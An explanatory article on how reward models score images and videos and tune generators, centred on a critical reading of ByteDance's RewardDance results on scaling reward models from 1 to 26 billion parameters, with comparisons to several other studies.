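# Does Scaling Reward Models in Size and Context Improve Image and Video Generation?

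## What does a reward model do for an image or video generator?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an image or video is for a given prompt, as a substitute for a person's judgement. Developers use these scores to tune a generator after its main training, or to pick the best of several outputs. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance, September 2025) scaled a reward model up to 26 billion parameters and reported that generators tuned with the larger versions produced better images and videos.

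### Why a generator needs an outside judge

Most current generators start from random noise and clean it up in small steps. In a flow model, the type behind many recent systems, training takes a real image $x$ and a sample of noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and the prompt and learns to predict $\epsilon - x$, the "velocity" that leads from image to noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, takes a small step against the predicted velocity, and repeats until no noise remains. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives 40 steps as the default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model. Older diffusion models mix in the noise on a different schedule and typically predict the noise itself, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu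 et al., 2025) shows that the sampling step has the same form for both kinds of model.

This training rewards the network for reproducing the statistics of its training images, and doesn't measure whether the result would please the person who typed the prompt. A rule can check some of what that person wants. If the prompt asks for four cars, an object detector can count them, and Liu and colleagues use a reward that falls as the count gets further from the number requested. But no formula covers lighting, composition or a believable hand, or how to trade them off against one another.

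People also disagree about which image is better. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two annotators comparing images made from the same prompt picked the same winner only 65% of the time. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Z-Reward* that visual preference is better seen as a spread of opinions than as a right answer.

### From human choices to a score

People can choose between two images fairly easily. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine images for each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine images gave up to 36 pairs. They got 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead built a web app where people typed their own prompts and picked the image they preferred. They collected over half a million examples this way, from users who actually wanted the picture.

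The usual way to turn such choices into a scorer is the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x^w, y) - r(x^l, y)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $x^w$ the image that people preferred, $x^l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1.

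Suppose the preferred image scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the first image. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other image, the loss would have been $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the network much more strongly. Equal scores give a 50% prediction and a loss of 0.69.

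The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would produce the same 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two separately trained reward models aren't comparable. The loss also keeps shrinking as the gap widens. Jin and colleagues object that training can therefore push two images' scores far apart even when the images deserve similar scores, and they train their own model to match the size of the gap in human ratings.

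### Regressive and generative scoring

The first widely used reward models were built on CLIP, a network with one encoder for text and another for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on their app's data, is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a learned constant. HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), is CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices. ImageReward is often grouped with these models, including in the *RewardDance* comparison table, but its backbone (the pretrained network it starts from) is BLIP, a related model. In Xu and colleagues' design, the text and image features interact before a small network produces the score. With the same training data, they got 65.1% accuracy with BLIP and 63.0% with CLIP.

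A CLIP-style scorer compresses the image and the prompt separately and compares them only at the end. Vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images or video as input, process the image and prompt together. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) adds a few layers to a VLM from the Qwen family to map its internal features to a score, and trains the result on 1.17 million comparisons. The model outputs an average and a spread for each image instead of a single number, so the spread can be wider for images that annotators judged inconsistently.

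All of these are regressive reward models, which produce a number through an added layer or an inner product. A generative reward model drops the added layer and gets its score from the words that the VLM would produce next. The simplest version needs no extra training. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a VLM the image, ask whether it is a good image of the prompt, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Wu, Gao and colleagues argue that generative reward models make better use of what a VLM learned in pretraining, because all of that pretraining was next-token prediction.

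This design uses probabilities between 0 and 1 as scores, so two images' scores can differ by at most 1. If a developer puts these scores directly into the Bradley-Terry loss, the highest preference probability the model can give is the 73% in the worked example above. Su and colleagues did this in one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter VLM. Their model fitted human preferences about two percentage points worse than one with a scoring layer, but it kept much more of the VLM's ability to count objects and read spatial relations. The 73% cap may explain part of the poorer fit, though they did not test for it.

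Other generative reward models use more of the output. Z-Reward averages a range of ratings, weighting each by its token's probability, which separates an image just below a "4" from one just above it. Some models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Reward models also differ in whether they rate an output alone (pointwise scoring) or against another output for the same prompt, called a reference example (pairwise scoring). In *RewardDance*, the pairwise version receives two images and the question "Is image 2 better than image 1?", and the reward is again the probability of "yes". Nearly every reward model described here learned from pairs, but PickScore and HPSv3 still score pointwise, because they need only one image after training. A pairwise scorer always needs a reference, and its score depends on which one it gets, since almost any image will get a high probability of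 "yes" when compared with a poor one.

### Three ways to use the score

Xu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) along with ImageReward. The generator makes an image, the reward model scores it, and backpropagation through both models gives the direction in which each of the generator's weights should move to raise the score.

Training a generator on a reward model's scores is difficult because an image takes dozens of steps to form. Xu and colleagues used their reward model to score unfinished images throughout a 40-step run. Every image scored low before step 15, and the scores distinguished good runs from bad ones only after about step 30. Their training method, ReFL, therefore runs the early steps without tracking gradients, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, and predicts the finished image from there. The reward model scores that prediction, and ReFL sends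 the gradient of the score back into the generator. Training was unstable when they used only the last step. ReFL also includes the generator's ordinary training loss to limit overfitting.

ReFL needs a differentiable reward, one whose score changes smoothly as the pixels change. The output of a scoring layer and the probability of "yes" are both differentiable, but a verdict parsed from written text generally isn't. A reward model can rank two finished images as people would and still work poorly with ReFL, because its gradient may lead to pixel changes no one would call an improvement. Memory also limits ReFL in practice, because gradients have to be computed through the reward model as well as the generator. Xue and colleagues cite this as a drawback of ReFL for video.

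**Group-relative reinforcement learning.** Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) came from work on language models, and in 2025 both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO adapted it to images. The generator makes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each output gets an "advantage" relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

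Training then makes the sampling steps that led to above-average images more likely and those that led to below-average images less likely, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. A flow model always turns the same starting noise into the same image, so its steps have no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step, in a way that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

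If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 give the same advantages, because normalisation discards the scale of the reward. This is convenient because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale, but it also means that tiny differences produce as strong a training signal as large ones, even if they are only noise. If all four scores are equal, the generator learns nothing from the group.

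GRPO does not need gradients from the reward model, so the reward can come from a written verdict or an object counter. Xue and colleagues also trained with rewards of just 0 or 1. GRPO does need the reward to correctly rank images that one generator made for the same prompt, and these often resemble each other closely. The reward is also given only once the image is complete. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the resulting problem of working out which of the many generation steps contributed to the score. DanceGRPO avoids this problem by giving every step the same advantage.

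The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among a generator's samples, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In best-of-N selection, the generator makes $N$ images and the user gets the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording of the prompt, then used PickScore to choose an image. People preferred the chosen image to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time. More elaborate versions score unfinished images and drop the weak candidates early.

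Selection needs no gradient. Ranking errors do harm only at the top, where picking the highest-scoring image favors whatever the reward model most overrates. This harm is limited because selection can only return images that the generator would have produced anyway, whereas ReFL and GRPO can move the generator towards images that it would never have made before. The drawback is that selection requires $N$ generations for each image kept.

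### Measuring the reward model and the generator

**Preference accuracy** is the share of human-labelled pairs that a reward model orders as people did. Random guessing normally scores 50%, but it scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test, which gives half credit in some cases involving ties. Human experts scored 68.0% on that test and PickScore 70.5%, though the experts were at a disadvantage because they were judging images for prompts that other people had written. On ImageReward's own test set, Su and colleagues measured 65.1% for ImageReward and 66.8% for the much larger HPSv3. These scores are close to the 65% rate at which two annotators agreed. A reward model could exceed that rate, because a scorer that always sided with the majority would match individual annotators more often than they match one another.

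In-domain accuracy is measured on unseen pairs from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain accuracy on pairs from other sources, with different prompts, generators or annotators. Out-of-domain accuracy better indicates how well a reward model will work with a generator whose images change during training.

The **alignment score** measures whether the generator's images or videos show the key elements that the prompt asked for, as judged by human raters. *RewardDance* scores images out of 100 on a set of 240 prompts. An ugly picture with the right number of dogs should score higher than a beautiful one with the wrong number.

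The **Good-Same-Bad (GSB) score** compares a generator with a baseline. Raters mark each of the generator's outputs as better, the same or worse, and the score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons. A generator with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses scores +30%, but so does one with 65 wins, no ties and 35 losses, so the score alone doesn't show how often raters saw no difference.

**GenEval** (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses software instead of human raters. Its 553 templated prompts, such as "a photo of [number] [objects]", cover single objects, pairs, counts, colours, positions and colours attached to particular objects. An object detector and a colour classifier then mark each image right or wrong. When the benchmark came out, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

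GenEval has become less reliable. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on eight generators and found that GenEval's software now marks good images as wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% by the software and 93.1% by human judgement. In a smaller check, *EPIC* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed. A gain of a few points on GenEval can therefore mean that a generator follows prompts better, or only that its images have become easier for an old detector to recognise.

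**Reward variance** is the spread of the scores a reward model gives to a generator's outputs. It requires no human ratings, so it measures quality indirectly at best.

### Reward hacking, and three claims to keep apart

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in true quality. When Xue and colleagues tuned FLUX, an open image generator, using only a version of HPSv2 as the reward, it tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images. Its HPSv2 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. GenEval's detector is less reliable on stylised pictures, which could explain part of that fall, but a CLIP-based measure of how well the images matched their prompts also dropped. The same reward improved both measures for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, so whether a reward gets hacked depends on the generator as well as the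 reward.

Calling a larger reward model "better" can therefore mean three things. It may order more human-labelled pairs correctly. It may train a better generator, which people have to establish by looking at the generator's output. Or it may resist exploitation, so that people's opinion of the output keeps rising with the score as training continues.

A reward model's accuracy on preference tests does not guarantee that it will improve a generator in training. Preference tests often pair images from different generators, which can be easy to tell apart. In Wu, Hao and colleagues' study, annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 62% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2, which was closer in quality. GRPO depends on comparisons between outputs of a single generator, where the differences are often finer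 still. Preference tests are even weaker evidence that a reward model resists exploitation, because training produces new images, selected for their high scores, that the annotators never saw. A better generator does not prove that the reward is hard to exploit either, since the developer may have stopped training before the generator began to exploit a flaw.

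## What happened when a reward model grew from 1 to 26 billion parameters?

In April 2025, ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* described replacing the CLIP reward used in the previous version of its text-to-image generator with VLMs. The developers scaled these from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and found that reward modelling improved with size, but the report gave no figures. Wu and colleagues published figures five months later for Seedream 3.0 and two other generators.

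### The five reward models

All five reward models start from InternVL, an open family of VLMs, in sizes of roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. An InternVL model consists mainly of a vision encoder, which turns an image into tokens, and a language model, which processes those tokens along with the text. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the InternVL report that Wu and colleagues cite, lists these parts. The four smaller models each have a vision encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, so nearly all of their growth is in the language model. The 26B model has a language model with 20 billion parameters and a vision encoder with 5.5 billion, so it also has far more capacity for processing images.

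The main version of the reward is pairwise, the probability of "yes" given two images, the prompt and an instruction:

$$r_\theta(x_1, x_2, y, i) = P_\theta(\text{“yes”} \mid x_1, x_2, y, i)$$

Here $x_1$ is the reference example, $x_2$ the image to be scored, $y$ the prompt and $i$ the instruction. In Wu and colleagues' example, the instruction tells the model to act as a professional evaluator of image quality and check the objects, any written text, the style and the surroundings.

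The design also allows training on written explanations. The verdict comes before the explanation, so computing the reward still requires only one predicted word. The 8B model in the main results apparently was not trained this way, because its score of 81.6 is the same as the score before such training in the paper's separate test of reasoning.

### From the score to the generator

Wu and colleagues used the reward in two ways, one of which was to train the generator with ReFL. ByteDance had already chosen this kind of training for its video generator. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) reports that maximising the reward directly was more efficient and effective than GRPO and two other common methods.

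The untuned generator first makes up to 16 candidate images for each prompt in these experiments. The reward model compares them in pairs, and a top-ranked one becomes the reference. During training, the generator makes a new image, the reward model estimates the probability that it beats the reference, and ReFL adjusts the generator to raise that probability. A larger reward model can therefore help both by choosing better references and by supplying a better gradient.

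The other use was Search over Paths, which uses extra computation on each image without changing the generator's weights. The method comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), though *RewardDance* cites a paper on language models for it, apparently by mistake. The sampler starts $N$ images from different noise and partly denoises each one. It then makes $M$ copies of each image, adds fresh noise to every copy, and denoises the copies slightly further than before. If the images had reached a noise level of 0.6, for example, the copies might go back up to 0.7 and then down to 0.5. The sampler predicts the finished image for each copy, a reward model scores the predictions, and the sampler keeps the $N$ highest-scoring copies. The cycle repeats until no noise remains, and the highest-scoring image is the result.

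Each round changes the images only a little. The method uses this kind of local search instead of plain best-of-N selection because best-of-N had overfit to the scorer's biases.

Scoring so many half-finished images takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues used a pointwise version of the reward model for the search. They trained this version with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a lightly weighted term that pushes it to output "yes" for preferred images and "no" for rejected ones.

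### Results for images

The generators were FLUX.1-dev and a version of Seedream 3.0 that had been fine-tuned with supervision on selected images but not yet trained on human feedback. The accuracy rows below are for the reward models, and the other rows give the generators' alignment scores out of 100.

| | No reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy (%) | – | 64.70 | 69.36 | 65.37 | 74.92 | 78.44 |
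| Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | – | 69.10 | 69.59 | 71.92 | 71.94 | 80.90 |
| FLUX.1-dev after ReFL | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 after ReFL | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedream 3.0 with Search over Paths | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

Every reward model raised both generators' scores, and the largest raised them most. FLUX gained 6.6 points with the 26B reward model, but more than half of that gain, 3.7 points, was already there with the 1B model. Scaling from 1B to 26B added the other 2.9 points, with a slight dip at 4B. Seedream gained 10.7 points with the 26B model but only 0.8 with the 1B model, so scaling accounted for 9.9 points, or 93% of its gain.

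Wu and colleagues don't explain this difference. Seedream started 7 points higher, so it may have made few of the obvious mistakes that a 1B model can detect. The paper's sample images fit that idea. With small reward models, the generator still fails on prompts that ask for specific numbers of several objects, but with the 26B model it gets them right. However, these are chosen examples, and they don't show what happened with FLUX.

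FLUX's curve also flattens sooner than Seedream's. From 4B upwards, Seedream's score after ReFL rose by about 2 points each time the reward model doubled in size, with no slowdown up to 26B. FLUX's score rose by 0.6 points in the last step, which more than tripled the reward model's size.

With the two smallest reward models, search worked slightly better than training, scoring 75.1 against 74.9 at 1B and 76.3 against 75.3 at 2B. Training was ahead from 4B on and led by 4.3 points at 26B. This is roughly what one would expect, because search can only choose among images the generator could already make, which limits both the benefit of a good scorer and the damage from a poor one. The comparison isn't clean, because search used the pointwise reward and training used the pairwise one. Search used no references, yet its scores also rose with reward model size, so the larger models' better choice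 of references can't be the whole explanation for the scaling.

Wu and colleagues also ran GenEval. With their reward model, FLUX's score rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream's from 0.69 to 0.79. Seedream improved most at counting, from 0.67 to 0.88, and FLUX at giving the right colour to the right object, from 0.45 to 0.64. GenEval's software scores recent generators imperfectly, but it is independent of ByteDance's raters, so gains of 9 and 10 points make it less likely that only those raters would find an improvement. The test compared generators with and without the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's size mattered.

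### Does a bigger generator need a bigger reward model?

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the full model's parameters. Its score also rose with the size of the reward model, but more slowly. When the reward model grew from 8B to 26B, the full model's score rose 3.2 points, from 81.6 to 84.8, and Lite's rose 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3.

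The first gain is larger both as a percentage of the starting score (3.9% versus 2.7%) and as a share of the points missing from a perfect 100 (17% versus 5%). The authors conclude that larger generators need correspondingly larger reward models to reach their full potential.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from two generators. A small generator may be unable to produce some of the scenes that a better reward model would favour, in which case more accurate feedback is partly wasted on it. This would support the paper's interpretation, but the experiment did not test it or show that generator size is what matters. FLUX gained only 0.6 points from the same step, even less than Lite, although it scored well above Lite with either reward model. The benefit of a very large reward model clearly varies between generators, but these three cases can't show why.

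### Results for video

The video experiments started from Seedance 1.0, again after supervised fine-tuning only. It can generate video from a prompt alone (text-to-video) or from a prompt and a first frame (image-to-video). Raters compared each tuned generator with this starting version, and the results are GSB scores.

| Task | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | +28% | +32% | +41% | +45% | +49% |
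| Image-to-video | +29% | +34% | +37% | +41% | +47% |

Both video rows rise at every step, without the dip that FLUX had at 4B. The 1B reward model already delivers over half of the final figure for each task, which is closer to the pattern for FLUX than for Seedream. Scaling added 21 percentage points for text-to-video and 18 for image-to-video.

The table compares the 26B and 1B versions with the untuned generator but not with each other, so an advantage of 21 points in GSB does not mean that raters would prefer the 26B version's videos by that margin. Equal steps in GSB also may not be equal steps in quality, because the score can't exceed 100% and gets harder to raise as fewer losses remain. Depending on the number of ties, +49% could mean winning 74.5% of comparisons and losing 25.5%, or winning 59.5% and losing 10.5%.

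Both tasks used ByteDance's own benchmark, SeedVideoBench-1.0, which has 300 prompts for each task, according to *Seedance 1.0*. If the raters judged one video per prompt, the text-to-video model had 147 more wins than losses with the 26B reward model and 84 more with the 1B reward model.

In a separate comparison with commercial systems, raters gave each video 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matched its prompt. Seedance with the new reward averaged 1.66 for text-to-video, just ahead of Google's Veo 3 at 1.63, and tied with Kling 2.1 at 1.65 for image-to-video. The whole system was therefore competitive in September 2025, but it's unclear from these scores how much the reward model contributed, because the competitors differ in other ways too.

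### Which accuracy predicts the result?

Wu and colleagues measured in-domain accuracy on 2,500 pairs held out from the reward models' training data. They measured out-of-domain accuracy on over 4,000 pairs sampled from public datasets, including the one Xu and colleagues collected for ImageReward.

In-domain accuracy doesn't rise steadily with reward model size. It drops by 4 points between the 2B and 4B models, or about 100 of the 2,500 pairs, which leaves the 4B model barely ahead of the 1B. Yet Seedream's largest gain, 4.2 points, came at this step. The authors infer that in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to the generator's quality, and that out-of-domain accuracy, which measures how well the reward model generalises, predicts it better.

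The backbones may be part of the reason for the drop. The 4B model uses a language model from the Qwen family, whereas the 2B and 8B models use InternLM. The 4B backbone scores higher than the 2B on a standard collection of vision-language tests (65.1 against 59.8, according to the InternVL report), so it isn't weak in general.

Out-of-domain accuracy ranks the five reward models in the same order as Seedream's scores, but the gains at each step match much less closely. Between 4B and 8B, out-of-domain accuracy rises from 71.92% to 71.94%, a difference of about one pair in 4,000, while Seedream gains 2.1 points and FLUX 0.8. The out-of-domain test didn't detect whatever made the 8B model better for training than the 4B, though in-domain accuracy rises by 9.6 points at that step. From 8B to 26B, out-of-domain accuracy rises by 9 points and Seedream gains 3.2. Seedream gains more than that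 between 2B and 4B, where out-of-domain accuracy rises by only 2.3 points.

The FLUX results contradict the claim more directly. FLUX's scores follow the order of in-domain accuracy, including the dip at 4B. That dip is only 0.2 points, too small to support a conclusion by itself, but the larger changes support the same conclusion. FLUX gained 1.7 points between 1B and 2B, when out-of-domain accuracy hardly changed, but only 0.6 points when out-of-domain accuracy rose by 9 points.

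Correlations across the five reward models give a rough summary:

| Correlation with | Seedream after ReFL | FLUX after ReFL |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Out-of-domain accuracy | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of parameter count | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Five points are far too few for the small differences here to mean much, but the paper's claim rests on the same five points, and they support it for only one of the two generators. Parameter count is a better predictor than either accuracy for both generators. Out-of-domain accuracy increases with each step up in reward model size, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Out-of-domain accuracy may be what helps the generator, or it may only increase alongside some other ability that comes with size. Testing this would require reward models of equal size but different out-of-domain accuracy.

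The 26B model's 80.90% accuracy is also surprisingly high for this kind of data. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 65% of the time. At that rate, even a scorer that always picked the majority's choice would match any one annotator at most about 77% of the time. The out-of-domain sample therefore probably contains many easier pairs, in which one image is plainly better. Training depends on finer distinctions, which may be why the large accuracy gain at 26B had such a modest effect.

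### What the raters judged

The image scores come from Bench-240, another ByteDance benchmark. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes it as 240 prompts, each in Chinese and English, with a mix of subjects based on user surveys. Some prompts come from public benchmarks, and others were written or selected by hand. Expert reviewers scored that earlier generator's images separately from 1 to 5 on alignment with the prompt, correct structure (such as the right number of fingers) and beauty. For the scaling experiment, Wu and colleagues report only alignment, and their video results also concern how well the videos match the text.

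The four criteria in the printed instruction all concern whether the image fits the prompt, so the experiment tests whether a larger reward model gives better feedback on much the same quality that raters then check as alignment. The test is fair but narrow, because alignment can improve while the pictures get uglier. According to ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0*, fine-tuning on highly artistic images makes the generated images more beautiful but inevitably worsens their match with the prompt, and the developers had to rebalance the training data to limit the loss. Using a reward to raise alignment again could make the images less beautiful, and the published scores would not show it.

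For video, alignment is an even smaller part of what viewers care about. *Seedance 1.0* used three reward models: one for basics such as alignment and stable structure, one for motion, and one for the beauty of individual frames. ByteDance worked with film directors on its criteria for judging videos. Motion came first among those criteria and covered extra limbs, impossible trajectories and subjects that hardly move. The scaling experiments don't show whether a motion or beauty reward would benefit from 26 billion parameters as much as an alignment reward did.

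Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their work focuses mainly on basic abilities such as alignment, and they leave motion, aesthetics, and generators that also edit images or work with sound to future research. They stopped at 26B but expect models of 70 or 100 billion parameters to bring further gains. That seems plausible for Seedream, whose score was still rising, and less so for FLUX. *PromptEcho* (2026) has since tested a 32B reward model, which beat an 8B one on most measures when training another image generator. Its reward needs no human preference labels, though, so the result doesn't extend Wu and colleagues' curve.

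## Do larger reward models judge images and videos more accurately?

Wu and colleagues' 26B reward model ordered 80.9% of out-of-domain pairs correctly, compared with 69.1% for their 1B model, but the two models' backbones differed in more than size. In two other studies that trained one design at several sizes on the same data, accuracy rose clearly up to 8B parameters and much less after that.

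### One design at several sizes

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built reward models for video. Their annotators marked each video as pass or fail on a single quality instead of choosing between two videos. Agreement among five annotators was 77% on this task and 55% on comparisons. Each ordinary training pair combines a video that passed with one that failed, and the two can come from different prompts.

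The backbones were InternVL3 models with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The in-domain test used held-out videos from the same source as the 250,000 annotated training videos. The out-of-domain videos came from other generators, including Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance 1.0. The margin in the table is the gap between the scores of passing and failing videos.

| | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
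| Physics and deformity: in-domain accuracy (%) | 76.25 | 78.48 | 78.57 |
| Physics and deformity: out-of-domain accuracy (%) | 77.65 | 81.43 | 81.71 |
| Physics and deformity: out-of-domain margin | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.19 |
| Text alignment: in-domain accuracy (%) | 77.48 | 79.02 | 78.83 |
| Text alignment: out-of-domain accuracy (%) | 58.45 | 63.46 | 65.29 |
| Text alignment: out-of-domain margin | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

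Size helped more on unfamiliar (out-of-domain) videos than on familiar ones. Lian and colleagues describe diminishing returns after 8B, but going from 1B to 8B doubles the model three times, while going from 8B to 14B doubles it less than once. Per doubling, out-of-domain accuracy on physics and deformity rose by about 1.3 points between 1B and 8B and 0.3 points between 8B and 14B. On text alignment, it rose by 1.7 points and then 2.3, so those accuracy gains did not slow.

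Neither gain after 8B is large enough to rely on. The main results in *SoliReward* list a model with exactly the same in-domain accuracies as the 8B model above, but out-of-domain accuracies of 80.08% and 60.25% instead of 81.43% and 63.46%. On both tasks, this difference is bigger than the gain from 8B to 14B, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the 8B model may already have enough capacity for the task, and that the 14B model probably needs more data, or more varied data, than they had. They cite the shrinking margin as a sign that the 14B model may be overfitting. This is weak evidence, because out-of-domain accuracy rose while the margin fell. An average margin can shrink because the model makes more confident mistakes, which would point to overfitting, or because it leaves smaller gaps on pairs it orders correctly, which might be harmless.

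Training the 8B and 14B models on a quarter, a half and all of the data would test whether data is the limit. If it is, the 14B model's lead should grow with the data, but if 8B is enough for the task, both models should level off together. Testing checkpoints from each of the three passes through the training data would also show whether the 14B model's out-of-domain margin peaked early and then fell. Noisy labels could also be a limit, since annotators disagreed on nearly a quarter of the videos, and more data of the same quality might not fix that.

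*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of sizes. Its model, UnifiedReward-Flex, writes criteria that suit the prompt, then uses them to compare two images or videos. It learned to do this by imitating explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second training stage used human preference labels to favour explanations that led to the right verdict. The table gives preference accuracy in percent on four public tests.

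| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, images | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, images | 64.6 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 65.2 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

Wang and colleagues call this a consistent improvement, although accuracy on MJ-Bench-Video fell by 0.7 points from 8B to 32B. Going from 2B to 8B raised accuracy by 4.9 points on average, while going from 8B to 32B, also a fourfold increase, raised it by only 0.4. For the 8B model, the second training stage alone raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points, depending on the test, which is a larger gain than it got from quadrupling in size.

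Human annotators agree with each other about 95% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so a ceiling on possible scores doesn't explain this flattening there. All four sizes were trained to imitate the same GPT-5.2 explanations, which may limit the largest one. Wu and colleagues' 26B model is an exception, with out-of-domain accuracy 9 points higher than their 8B model's. But it also had a far larger vision encoder, and none of these experiments varied the vision encoder and the language model separately.

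### Judges without preference training

A developer can also skip preference training and ask a general VLM which of two images is better. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested many such judges in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The text-to-image part of their benchmark has 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. To choose them, the team first ran nine VLMs over a larger set and removed the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because those were too easy to distinguish good judges from bad ones. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped those on which the annotators were split or unsure, which left pairs that are hard for VLMs but clear to people.

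Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the images swapped, so a judge that always picks the first image scores 50%. Some of the Qwen3-VL models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Family | Size | Text-to-image accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 51.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 50.4 |
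| Qwen2.5-VL | 72B | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32B | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, mixture of experts | 30B, 3B active | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, mixture of experts | 235B, 22B active | 62.0 |

Within each family of dense models, the larger ones judged more accurately. The 235B mixture-of-experts model did worse than the dense 32B model, which is less surprising given that it has only 22 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion. But with 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

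A model's age mattered as much as its size. Qwen3-VL-8B matched Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is nine times larger but a generation older. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL and all three Gemma models were among the nine models used to filter the pairs. The filter removed many pairs that they got right, so the gap may be slightly exaggerated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose size isn't public, scored highest, at 74.4%.

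The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) breaks these scores down by prompt source. Moving from Qwen3-VL-8B to 32B added 8.1 points on prompts from WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge, and between 3.2 and 5.5 points on the other four sources. Larger language models generally store more facts, so size could plausibly help on WISE prompts, but that portion has only 111 pairs.

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of model generation. The untuned Qwen3.5-9B was 66.3% accurate, close to the 66.6% of the older and much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Training the 9B model on about 32,000 preference pairs to write a scoring rubric for each prompt and apply it to both images raised its accuracy to 72.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%. The 235B model scored 4.6 points higher here than in Hu and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, so how a developer sets up the judge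 can matter as much as a large change in size.

Scores rise more steeply with model size for image editing. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), untuned Qwen3-VL models averaged 43% on edited images at 4B, 47% at 8B and 58% at 32B. The Qwen3.5 models rose from 38% at 2B to 54% at 9B and 67% at 27B. An editing judge has to check that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed, which may need more capacity than comparing two finished images.

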